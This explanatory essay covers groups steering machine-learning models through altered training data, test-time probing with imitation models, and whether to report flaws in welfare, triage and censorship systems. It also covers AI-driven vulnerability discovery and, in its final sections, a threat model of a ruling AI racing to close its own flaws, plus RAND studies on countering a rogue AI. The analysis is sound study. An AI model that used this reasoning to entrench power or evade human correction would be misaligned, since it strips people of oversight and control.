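Several groups may try to influence the same model. In the bound by Battiloro and colleagues, a second group lowers the first group's guaranteed success rate if it wants a different answer from the model and some of its altered records contain the first group's signal. Suppose the first group contributes 1 per cent of the data and the second contributes 3 per cent, and 10 per cent of the second group's altered records contain the first group's signal. The first group's guaranteed success rate is then 60 per cent instead of 90. This reduction disappears if both groups want the same answer, so a common goal can matter as much as size. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends these results and confirms that the bounds hold for classifiers trained on altered US Census data.

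*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) includes an experiment in which one group promotes one class while another tries to demote a second class. Groups can also fail because their own members make mistakes, which *Sync or Sink* (2025) studies. If 40 per cent of the 1 per cent group forget to add the signal, the rest add it to only 0.6 per cent of the data, and the guarantee falls to about 83 per cent.

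Operators can weaken such a group without knowing it exists. Training with *differential privacy*, which is used mainly to protect personal data, limits each person's influence on the model and adds random noise. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) derives a bound in which more noise lowers the success a group can count on. The noise usually makes the model less accurate too, so an operator has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

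A group can also work together without altering the training data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) describes people who pool their questions to a system and the answers they received, then use them to train imitation models. They look for input changes that correct the imitation's mistakes and make the same changes to what they submit to the real system. People with only black-box access can therefore test changes on the imitation models, and the operator sees no obvious probing after the first round of questions. The method assumes that the real model stays the same. Defences can block it, but they also make the system less accurate. Nobody knows whether these defences would stop people who want to correct errors more often than people with worse aims.

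### Why people may not join

Taking part costs time and may put an account at risk, while people who stay out may benefit anyway. Hardt and colleagues describe this with a simple condition. If *S* is the benefit that the group achieves, *c* the cost of joining and γ the fraction of the benefit that outsiders get for free, a self-interested person joins only if

S > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose the largest possible benefit is 1, people give up 0.1 to join, and outsiders get 80 per cent of the benefit. People will join once the group achieves a benefit above 0.5. With the 0.1 per cent signal from before, a group with 0.2 per cent of the data can guarantee about that much, and from then on everyone has a reason to join. But if outsiders get 95 per cent of the benefit, the group would have to achieve a benefit above 2, which is impossible, so nobody has a selfish reason to join.

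A planted signal is especially easy to use without helping to plant it, because anyone who learns of it can add it later. Members could keep it secret, but secrecy makes recruiting harder. #DeclineNow instead made staying out unpleasant. Its moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 rule, and one said she had suspended hundreds. Dubal thought the shaming may have contributed to any success the group had, because people rarely keep to such agreements without a penalty. The moderator who had suspended hundreds eventually left because of the toxic atmosphere.

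Others may gain more from a tactic than the people it was meant to help. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions a strategy for getting underrepresented musicians more exposure on streaming services. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns that someone who controls many playlists could use such a strategy for private gain, and that popular artists could use it to become even more popular.

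### What a right to information changes

The Shipt workers had to collect thousands of records to learn how a new formula affected them. The EU Platform Work Directive should make some of that work unnecessary. According to Human Rights Watch, the directive requires platforms to explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such a system. Workers would then know when a formula changed and could compare their pay before and after.

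Knowing which inputs matter can make a search much shorter. In the earlier example of thirty yes-or-no facts, a disclosure that only five affect a particular decision would cut about a billion combinations to 32, which a few dozen couriers could try in a week. Such disclosures help most with finding loopholes in rules, like the one on late cancellations at Foodinho. An explanation of the main factors would not reveal which tiny change to a photograph fools a face check, because the operator usually doesn't know that either.

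The Directive can also reduce the need for exploits. Besides asking for a human review, workers can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports. A courier whom the app blocked by mistake is better off contesting the block than trying to trick the program.

So far, few countries have put these rights fully into national law. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) found that no country had fully adopted the rules by late October. Only three had done so by late November, days before the deadline of 2 December 2026. Eight others, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch. Poland published a draft in August that goes further than the Directive requires. The Czech Republic expected its main provisions to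 take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). The European Commission can take late countries to court, but employers' groups have asked it to rewrite parts of the Directive.

The Directive may also affect which tactics workers can use. It presumes that workers are employees if the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise, as Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. #DeclineNow relied on the freedom of independent contractors to refuse any order. Couriers who become employees may lose some of that freedom, depending on national law and their contracts. The Directive could therefore leave them knowing more about how the app sets their pay but less able to raise it by declining orders.

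## Should people report a vulnerability in a system that governs them?

Someone who finds a way around an automated decision can use it quietly, share it or report it. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a report protects the public, because the operator can fix the flaw before criminals use it. That makes sense for a flaw in a bank's website, which the bank and its customers both want fixed. But suppose a benefits office uses a program to pick people for fraud checks. The program has wrongly picked one claimant three times, and she discovers that a harmless change to her form keeps her off the list. If she reports this, the office will probably fix the flaw, and the program may pick her again.

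This conflict arises only when a flaw helps the people the system governs. The face check that closed itself only hurt Foodinho's couriers, so they would have lost nothing by reporting it.

Researchers who studied China's internet censorship system, the Great Firewall, faced the same choice. The firewall is not an AI system, but their reasoning also applies to one. *Wallbleed* (2025) describes a flaw that made the firewall leak fragments of its memory, including other people's internet traffic. The researchers worried that reporting the flaw would help the censors. They decided to report it eventually, after using it to study the firewall, because others could use the leak to spy on people and because fixing it would not make the censorship more effective. They would have felt no obligation to report an error that only let some banned connections through. They wrote that their allegiance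 was "not to bug-fixing in the abstract, but to the security of users". The censors patched the flaw before the researchers could report it. The conference that accepted the paper did not endorse its methods, according to CyberInsider's *Wallbleed flaw in China's Great Firewall exposed private data*.

For any flaw, their reasons suggest asking who could get hurt if it stays open and whether fixing it would give the operator more power over people.

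### Who gains from an attack

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that security work on trained models has political effects because it changes what operators and subjects can do to each other. A face-recognition program can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other.

Several attacks could help the people a system watches or judges. *Membership inference* estimates whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Someone could use it to find out whether a company had trained its face recognition on their picture, which might help them sue. Photographers could use adversarial examples to post pictures of a protest without exposing the protesters to face recognition. If a lender keeps its model secret, reconstructing it through an attack may be one of the few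 ways to find out whether race or gender affects who gets credit.

Defences against these attacks can therefore suppress dissent or block an investigation, even if their designers intended neither. But they can also protect other people the system governs. A lender that makes its model harder to reconstruct may be hiding discrimination, protecting its customers' private data, or both.

Resistance can also provoke heavier surveillance. Albert and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario, based on published techniques, in which protesters wear masks and the state buys software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to specially patterned clothing and then to 3D-printed glasses. Finally the state switches from recognising faces to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk.

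Albert and colleagues compare this field to the commercial spyware industry, whose products authoritarian governments have used against activists. Campaigners, governments and companies responded with human-rights standards for spyware vendors, and Albert and colleagues want similar standards for companies that sell or secure AI systems. Under these standards, vendors would turn away customers with poor human-rights records and refuse to harden a system against protesters. Their products would record attacks and could switch themselves off when someone misused them.

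They admit that voluntary rules have struggled to stop abuses of spyware. The comparison is also imperfect, because a spyware company can refuse a sale, while researchers publish many defences for anyone to use. A record of attacks on a face-recognition system could also identify protesters who tried to avoid it.

### What researchers say their work is for

In 2020 NeurIPS, a large AI conference, required researchers to include a statement on the possible social effects of their work, good and bad. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good*, used these statements to study how specialists in attacks and defences see their field. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "attack", "robust" and "poison", checked the 154 matches by hand and kept 91, of which 88 had a statement.

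The four researchers read most of the conference's 16 "spotlight" papers, looking for common assumptions, and turned these into yes-or-no questions. All four answered the questions for each spotlight paper, and two researchers answered them for each of the other papers. They discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

| Assumption in the statement | Present | Absent | Unclear or not addressed |
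|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack is good in itself, whatever the system does | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

Their summary says that most of these researchers hold both assumptions. Most do hold the first, but the second appears in only 43 per cent of all statements, though in 83 per cent of those that took a position. Only 13 statements mentioned harm to society apart from security problems.

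The statements are limited evidence of what people believe. They were a new requirement, and 58 of the 88 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions. The four researchers also favoured socially useful attacks and had to interpret what others wrote. Later work by Hardt and colleagues on groups that steer a model shows that the field has since changed somewhat. Still, if a security team does think this way, a claimant who reports a way she found around a fraud check should expect the team to patch it rather than discuss whether the check is fair.

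### The case for reporting

A flaw that helps a desperate claimant may help criminals much more. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, explains how traders exploited a largely automated Danish system with 4,170 claims for dividend tax refunds between August 2012 and July 2015. They sold shares just before a dividend and delivered them afterwards, which obscured who owned the shares and let two parties claim back the same tax. The system, which did not use AI, paid out about £1.4 billion. An English court dismissed the tax authority's fraud claim because the authority had not shown that anyone misled its system into paying. Denmark may still recover the money through an appeal due in March 2027, but an early warning would have cost far less.

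Evasion can also shift checks onto other people. Suppose an office checks the 5,000 highest-scoring claims each month, and 1,000 people learn how to get off the list. The office then checks the next 1,000 instead. In Britain, only 21 per cent of the welfare department's Targeted Case Reviews find a payment error, according to research cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. At that rate, about 790 of the 1,000 replacements would have correct payments. Other claimants would have less reason to object to the trick if the office checked everyone above a fixed score, because it would then spare 1,000 people without exposing anyone else to a check.

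A public report can also change the rule for everyone. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* describes how Arkansas used an algorithm that cut disabled residents' home care until a court struck it down. A resident who had worked out how to answer the assessment might have kept her own hours of care, but that would not have helped other residents.

### The case for silence

That argument assumes someone will act on a report in time. An opinion piece in The Contrarian collects cases where nobody did. In Indiana, an automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. Michigan's MiDAS program accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and an audit found that 93 per cent of its flags were wrong. If a trick had hidden 100 typical flagged people from MiDAS, it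 would have prevented about 93 false accusations and seven correct ones. These are among the worst known cases, but they show that a formal right to appeal may not help.

People may not know whether a model affected their case. A member of the British parliament asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation and how many of those referrals were upheld. The 22 October reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave neither figure and said the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. In November the department confirmed that it was testing a model to select claims for review. Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation and staff make the final decision. But a claimant who gets a review letter would struggle to tell what role a model had played.

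People who report a flaw also risk retaliation. A claimant has to explain how she found it, and the office that reads her explanation also decides on her payments. It might treat her experiment as attempted fraud. An anonymous report is safer, but if only a few forms contain the change she tested, the office can search its records for them. The safe harbours that protect security researchers would rarely cover her.

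Some people would refuse to help a system they consider illegitimate, however well it treated them. The firewall researchers held that the only correct fix for a flaw like the one they found was to remove the censorship devices. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that ruled people with no human above it. Someone who reported an escape route to that AI would lose the route, and no court could use the report to change the AI's rules. But people easily misjudge legitimacy when they have something to gain, and almost anyone whose claim was rejected can find a reason to call the system unfair.

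Publishing a flaw without telling the operator first is often a poor compromise, because the operator can read it too. Publishing works better for evidence of harm that the operator would prefer to ignore.

### A welfare-fraud score

The French family-benefits fund, CNAF, scores households to decide whom to check. In 2024, people on the minimum-income benefit RSA made up 13 per cent of recipients but 51 per cent of the checks that came from data mining, according to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi*. That made them about seven times as likely as other recipients to get such a check. They may have more errors in their files, so the figures alone don't prove that the score is unfair. But the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained an internal study from 2025 that, according to the group's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring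 algorithm* (2026), recognised discriminatory effects.

People who find that such a score picks too many poor households should report it, since a fix would help them. They should also report a flaw that lets anyone invent a child or hide income, because organised fraudsters would use it to take money from the same public budget.

It is harder to say what someone should do about a change that lowers an honest person's score without affecting what she is owed. France's employment agency has tested a similar tool, trained on 60,000 past checks, to find jobseekers who may not be looking hard enough for work. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026) reports that the tool uses 26 variables, including some on how visible a jobseeker is, such as whether their CV is on the agency's website. If posting a CV lowered the score, a jobseeker who posted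 one would not be deceiving anyone. Keeping quiet about this effect seems defensible, at least while there is no good way to contest a check, but reporting it would be more useful, because it would be evidence that the score partly measures who is comfortable with websites.

Outsiders can't test this, because the agency has not disclosed how the tool combines the variables. The British welfare department has also withheld information. It released an analysis showing that an earlier model selected people of different ages and nationalities at different rates, but blacked out which groups it selected more often. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that officials said this was to stop people "gaming the system". Those details could help a fraudster avoid a check, but they could also help an honest claimant show that the checks are unfair.

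### A hospital triage model

A hospital might use a model to read patients' descriptions of their symptoms and decide who sees a doctor first. A man with a mild complaint could discover that using the word "crushing" moves him from eighth place to first. If each consultation takes 20 minutes, the seven people he passes wait a total of 140 extra minutes, and one of them may be having a heart attack.

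He should report the vulnerability, not use it. Using it would harm strangers who can't protect themselves, while fixing it would give the hospital no new power over him. The hospital and its patients also mostly want the same thing, which is for the sickest people to go first.

Suppose instead that the model underrates people who describe a heart attack in unusual words. A patient should immediately tell a nurse, who may be able to overrule the model, and whoever understands the flaw should tell the hospital the same day. Keeping the flaw secret for the usual few months would be hard to justify. A public warning could help too, but it should tell people with certain symptoms to ask for a nurse. If the warning included the magic word, everyone might use it, and the word would no longer help the model tell patients apart.

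Companies that run medical systems can also have incentives that conflict with patients' interests. Since January 2026, US Medicare has used an AI program called WISeR in six states to screen certain treatments that doctors order. The Contrarian reports that its contractors earn a share of the savings from their denials. A patient who found wording that got a necessary treatment approved would be in much the same position as the honest claimant with the fraud score.

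### Going through someone else

A finder can also report a flaw to someone with more power than she has and less to fear from the operator. This usually won't keep the flaw open as a means of escape, because the operator eventually has to learn of it. But she can hope for a better rule, and perhaps some protection for her identity.

Regulators can demand records that no claimant could get, as Italy's data-protection authority did with Foodinho. Ombudsmen can at least draw attention to a problem. France's Defender of Rights, Claire Hédon, has warned about benefits suspended because of false alarms and about people who can't contest criteria they don't know, according to Entrevue's *Fraude sociale, algorithmes et droits*. But not every country has a suitable authority. According to the transparency group Civio (2025), Spain's Supreme Court noted that no independent body there supervised this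 kind of software.

A union can combine many members' experiences so that no single complaint identifies anyone. Several French unions, including the CGT, joined the court case against CNAF's score in January 2026 (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). Journalists can check a flaw and describe the damage without printing instructions for exploiting it. Radio France's investigative unit and La Quadrature du Net published the employment agency's internal document while the tool, which might eventually profile more than six million people, was still in testing.

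Courts can force an operator to change, but they are slow. In 2018, Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, the program that decides who gets an electricity discount in Spain. According to the Tribunal Supremo's judgment (2025), the government replied that applicants who disagreed with a refusal should prove they met the legal requirements, and did not need to show that the program had malfunctioned. Doing so might correct one refusal, but any error in the program would remain and could affect the next applicant.

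A government expert also claimed that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities. The court objected that this would let the state refuse every request for code. It added that outside scrutiny can reveal unnoticed vulnerabilities and get them fixed. It called this benefit as hypothetical as the risk and wanted judges to weigh the two in each case. Civio won in September 2025, after seven years. It is now preparing requests for other programs, including some used in social security (Vink, 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services*). CNAF released the code for its current score in January 2026, having refused before. Code reveals less about a trained model than about a program that follows written rules, like BOSCO.

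A court can also order the operator to listen to the people affected. In May 2026 France's highest administrative court ruled on an online platform, not an AI system, that had wrongly blocked some people from renewing their residence permits. The court gave the authorities six months to let users report such errors and correct their own files, according to Conseil d'État's *Public services* (2026). With such a channel, the claimant whom the fraud program keeps picking could report the false alarms and would have less need of her trick.

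## Would a far more capable AI close its vulnerabilities first?

An operator may find a flaw by searching for it, even if nobody warns them about it. Until recently, this took skilled people a long time, so outsiders had a fair chance of finding the flaw first. In 2026, AI models began to find thousands of flaws in ordinary software. The same ability could let an AI system repair its own flaws before the people it controls found one to exploit.

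### What Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected companies access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic (2026) named the effort Project Glasswing and claimed that such models could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Within weeks about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company invited about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

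Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was an early user, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains how the search works. A control program gives the model one file of Firefox's code and tells it that the file contains a bug. The model has to find the bug, write a test that triggers it, and run the test. If Firefox crashes in a recognisable way, the bug is probably real. Earlier models had only read the code and raised so many false alarms that Mozilla could not use them on a large scale.

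Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from between 20 and 30 in most months of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of these for a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those "high", meaning that normal use such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One bug found by Mozilla's AI search was 20 years old. The 180 bugs don't amount to 180 ways to break into Firefox, because Mozilla rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes and rarely checks whether an attack would work. Firefox also runs each website in a closed-off process, so an attacker usually has to combine several bugs.

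Security researchers had earlier found several ways out of that closed-off process, all based on tampering with shared objects called prototypes. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter the prototypes, rather than fixing each route separately. Mozilla's logs show that the model tried this kind of attack many times without success.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has had any time to fix it) reports that Mozilla knows of no type of vulnerability that people can find and this model can't. It also reports that the model has found no vulnerability that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If the first observation holds for other software, there would be no type of flaw in code that only people could find.

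Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. If he is right, an AI in power would have a smaller lead over the people it controls, because they might get a comparable tool.

### Finding is faster than fixing

Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for its Claude models up to 2 November.

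| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public list, along with 1,654 duplicates. It isn't clear why the two counts differ so much. By either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

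Schneier had complained in June that Anthropic released no details and simply asked for trust. The public list partly addresses his complaint. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding. Outsiders can later use the fingerprint to check that nobody rewrote the finding, but not to check that the flaw is real.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of what they reviewed, a figure that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 of the reports Anthropic sent him. He had confirmed six vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and found that 19 of the reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic now sends many reports without outside review to maintainers who ask for them,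 which may explain part of the gap.

Even a wrong report takes an expert's time, because showing that nobody can exploit a suspected flaw is often harder than confirming a real one. OpenSSL encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. By the project's own account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, it received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, 43 led to a published entry in the CVE catalogue.

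Some projects have stopped paying for reports. Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty in January 2026, and Google suspended its bounty for open-source software in October, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. The usual 90-day deadline before publication is also poorly suited to this volume of reports, and OpenAI had already announced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it would set no deadline by default.

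Companies fix their own code much faster. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using a less powerful model. Microsoft's July update fixed 622 vulnerabilities, compared with 169 in April, according to WeLiveSecurity. So the delay seems to come mostly from a shortage of people and from having to rely on someone else to make the repair.

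An AI that maintained its own code would have neither problem if it could also do the checking, but so far people still do much of that. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repairs. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. An AI that acted on every raw finding would keep rewriting code that worked, and each rewrite could introduce a new bug.

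### Flaws that don't crash

All of these bugs were in code, so after a programmer changes the faulty line, rerunning the same test shows whether Firefox still crashes. The flaws that training leaves in a model have no faulty line to change, and they usually don't cause a crash. When a face recognition system accepts the wrong person, the software runs normally, and only someone who knows who is in the photograph can tell that it made a mistake.

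Schneier (2021) argued in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that an AI can search for ways around a system only if the rules and the goal are precise enough for a computer and it gets feedback on how well it is doing. Browser code meets these conditions unusually well. An AI that searched its own behaviour for flaws would need a way to tell which of its answers were wrong. It could judge them itself, but a model that mistakes one face for another will probably also judge that answer to be correct. A second model might do better, although models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses.

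Programs can check some behaviour automatically, such as whether an agent sent an e-mail it should not have sent. OpenAI used such checks to train GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, which made the model much harder to hijack but did not protect it from every new attack. Training can evidently reduce such flaws, but no experiment has shown it removing all of them.

An AI that judged its own answers better might get further, and tests of today's models can't rule that out. The proofs about filters and undetectable backdoors set limits on what even a very capable AI could find in a model, but they apply only to models that someone has built in a particular way.

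An AI could also hand some decisions over to ordinary code. This might work for allocating shifts, where a formula like the one in Florence is easy to inspect, but it wouldn't work for recognising faces. The weak point would then be loopholes in the rules. Schneier (2026) expects AI to uncover large numbers of vulnerabilities in all sorts of rule systems, as it now does in software. Human institutions are slow to fix them. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier noted that the error that taxed bereaved military families had gone unfixed for almost four years, although everyone agreed it was a mistake. An AI that didn't need a parliament's approval could change a rule overnight, so its written rules might be the easiest part of it to repair.

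### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

Whether anyone can ever finish this work depends on how many flaws there are. At the 2014 Black Hat conference, the security specialist Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, according to Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine*. Schneier raised the same question in The Atlantic at about the same time. Each repair makes the software noticeably safer if vulnerabilities are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense. To use the numbers in HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, fixing one of six flaws removes a sixth of the problem, while fixing one of 6,000 removes a six-thousandth.

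The number of flaws also affects how long one stays secret. Two people searching software with six flaws will soon find the same one, but with 6,000 flaws, each could keep one secret for years without the other finding it.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report from the research institute RAND, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret. On average, such a flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years after its discovery, and outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile within a year. These figures are now out of date, because humans did nearly all the searching then. If an AI searched a hundred times as hard, and lifetimes shrank in proportion, 6.9 years would become about 25 days.

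Overlap between searchers can also give an estimate of the total. HackerOne explains the method with frogs. Someone catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later they catch 62, of which six carry a mark. The estimate for the whole pond is

41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424 frogs

The method assumes that the two catches are independent, and with AI tools they often aren't. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system, called its private list for reporting security flaws "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Many people had run the same AI tools and reported the same flaws. Duplicates lower the estimate, which would fall to 85 if the second catch included 30 marked frogs instead of six. But many duplicates may mean only that people are searching the same places, not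 that few flaws remain.

Mozilla argues that Firefox's defects are finite because people designed it in separate parts so that they could reason about it, and that defenders can now find them all. Empirical Security, by contrast, holds that vulnerabilities are dense. It credits Jonathan Spring of Carnegie Mellon University with a proof that connects listing them to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop running, which no method can solve for every possible program. But this limit applies to programs in general and doesn't establish how many flaws a particular program has. For example, a five-line program may have none, and a person can check that.

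The two positions are closer than they sound, since 6,000 flaws are both dense and finite. The search has become faster, though. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, describes a move from sparse to dense sampling, in which AI begins to cover code that people could only spot-check. He expects this to favour defenders in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach users too slowly. Schneier (2026) predicts that the number of flaws found will keep rising, then fall as the AIs run out of flaws to find, but does not say when. A lasting fall while the models keep improving would be good evidence that he and Mozilla are right. Nobody has reported one yet, and Mozilla says it has not found all the flaws in Firefox.

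Mozilla also sees a risk that its argument could fail as AI writes more of the code. Software may become too complicated for people to understand, and its bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. An AI that kept rewriting itself would run the same risk.

Counting flaws one by one makes little sense for learned behaviour. In the 2014 experiment with handwritten digits, small changes fooled the classifier on nearly every image. That model's flaws can fairly be called "dense", and so far every method of making such models safer has left many images open to attack.

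### A race for the first find

A simple model shows why the number of flaws matters so much. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose an AI and the people it controls look for the same flaws. If the AI finds one first, it closes it, and if the people find it first, they can use it. Let *q* be the chance that people reach any given flaw first, and *n* the number of flaws. Then

P(people are first to at least one flaw) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

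If *q* is 1 per cent, people win at least one of 10 flaws about 10 per cent of the time and at least one of 100 about 63 per cent of the time.

If both sides search at steady rates, *q* is the people's share of all the searching. A value of 1 per cent means the AI finds flaws 99 times as fast as the people do. The table shows what happens as the AI's lead grows.

| The AI's search speed, compared with the people's | 10 flaws | 100 flaws | 1,000 flaws |
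|---|---|---|---|
| about 100 times (q = 1%) | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| about 1,000 times (q = 0.1%) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| about 10,000 times (q = 0.01%) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If there are ten times as many flaws, people can search ten times more slowly and still have the same chance of finding one before the AI closes it, so the dispute over density matters here. A fast AI would nearly always close every flaw first if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense enough, people would nearly always find at least one in time.

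The formula assumes that the races are independent, which is its weakest point. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that people have a method the AI lacks, and that they win half the races with it and none without it. They still win 1 per cent of races on average, but their chance of winning at least one of 100 is about 2 per cent instead of 63 per cent. The duplicates on the Linux mailing list suggest that this kind of dependence is common. People who search with an older model of the same type as the AI would mostly find vulnerabilities it had already closed.

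Unequal flaws change the result in the other direction. If the AI can't see one particular flaw, its speed at finding the other 99 doesn't matter, because people win whenever they find that one. Such a blind spot is most likely in learned behaviour, since the AI may be unable to recognise its own wrong answers. In the red-teaming experiments with chatbots, people and programs also found different failures, which gives people some reason to search by hand.

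Repairs can create new flaws for people and the AI to race for. If an AI retrains itself every month and creates ten new flaws each time, there will have been 120 races after a year. With *q* at 1 per cent, people have a 70 per cent chance of winning at least one. If each round instead creates half as many new flaws as the one before, starting with ten, the total never exceeds 20 and people's chance never exceeds about 18 per cent. An AI could also stop changing itself to avoid creating new flaws, but it would then keep any it hadn't noticed, and the world around it would keep changing.

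A flaw that people reached first would also have to be usable and last long enough. If only one in 20 met both conditions, their chance with 100 flaws would fall from 63 to about 5 per cent. Layers of defence would also lower their chance. Attackers on Firefox often need more than one bug. If people similarly needed one flaw in each of three layers, with 100 flaws per layer, their chance of being first to at least one in every layer would be 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 25 per cent.

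### An AI with no operator

None of the sources on software flaws cited here is about an AI that rules people with no human above it. Their arguments apply to that case only by extension, and some apply better than others.

The AI's speed is the best-supported advantage. Schneier wrote in 2021 that AIs would hack at a speed, scale and scope that human institutions can't match, and Mozilla's 423 repairs in one month support his claim for code. Unlike today's defenders, a ruling AI could also install a repair everywhere at once, if it controlled all the machines it ran on. Many users now install updates late, and Schneier warns that AIs can work out from a published patch how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. People under a ruling AI could use this method against it only if they obtained its code from before and after a repair.

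The AI could also watch for attempts and punish them. Operators already do this on a small scale, as the shift-booking couriers and the closed OpenAI accounts show. If each attempt were 100 times as likely to be detected as to succeed, and 100 people each kept trying until they succeeded or were caught, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeded. But the AI would catch about 99 of them on average, so few people would volunteer. The AI could learn from everyone it caught, so later attempts would be less likely to succeed than the first.

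An AI might learn from a successful attack that leaves a record, so the exploit might work only once, which wouldn't be enough for people who wanted lasting control. But fixing one vulnerability doesn't necessarily fix the next, as OpenAI found with the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A far more capable AI might recognise the whole family of attacks from one example and repair itself in minutes, but both ideas are conjecture.

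The strongest general argument in the people's favor is that they need to find only one flaw, while the AI has to find them all. Mozilla says this is why attackers have had the advantage in software until now. One flaw may be enough to change a single decision, such as whether a name stays on a list, but taking power away from the AI would probably require a chain of flaws, all open at the same time.

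Skill at a task has not reliably made AI systems robust. The more capable language models in a public attack competition were not much safer than the others. These results show that a highly skilled system can still be vulnerable. But the models did not look for their own flaws during the attack and could not stop the attackers from practising, so the results don't show that an AI that put most of its ability into defending itself would remain vulnerable.

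Timing might help people more than either argument. In a 2021 article, Schneier expected AI to favour defenders in the long run, because they can search for flaws before a system goes into use, but he warned of a dangerous transition while older systems remain. An AI that came to power soon would inherit today's software, including thousands of reported but unfixed flaws. It might fix them quickly, but people would probably have their best chance before it did. They might not understand the situation early enough to use that chance.

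Finally, an AI depends on electricity, chips and networks, as every existing system does. But this dependence is hardly a hidden vulnerability, since the AI would know about it and could guard it.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study for RAND, examines three ways to attack an AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. The first is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, which sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. The second is to shut down the global internet, and the third is to send a specialised AI against the rogue one. According to Deep News' summary, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the three is reliable, and all of them could also do catastrophic damage to people.

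RAND also ran an exercise four times in which participants played a US National Security Council committee during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Both projects assume that a working government still opposes the AI. People already governed by an AI would be unlikely to have nuclear weapons or control of the internet.

People might still run the AI's power stations and chip factories. As long as the AI needed them, they could bargain by refusing to work, as the #DeclineNow couriers did by refusing low offers. This wouldn't exploit a vulnerability, and it would stop working once machines could do those jobs.
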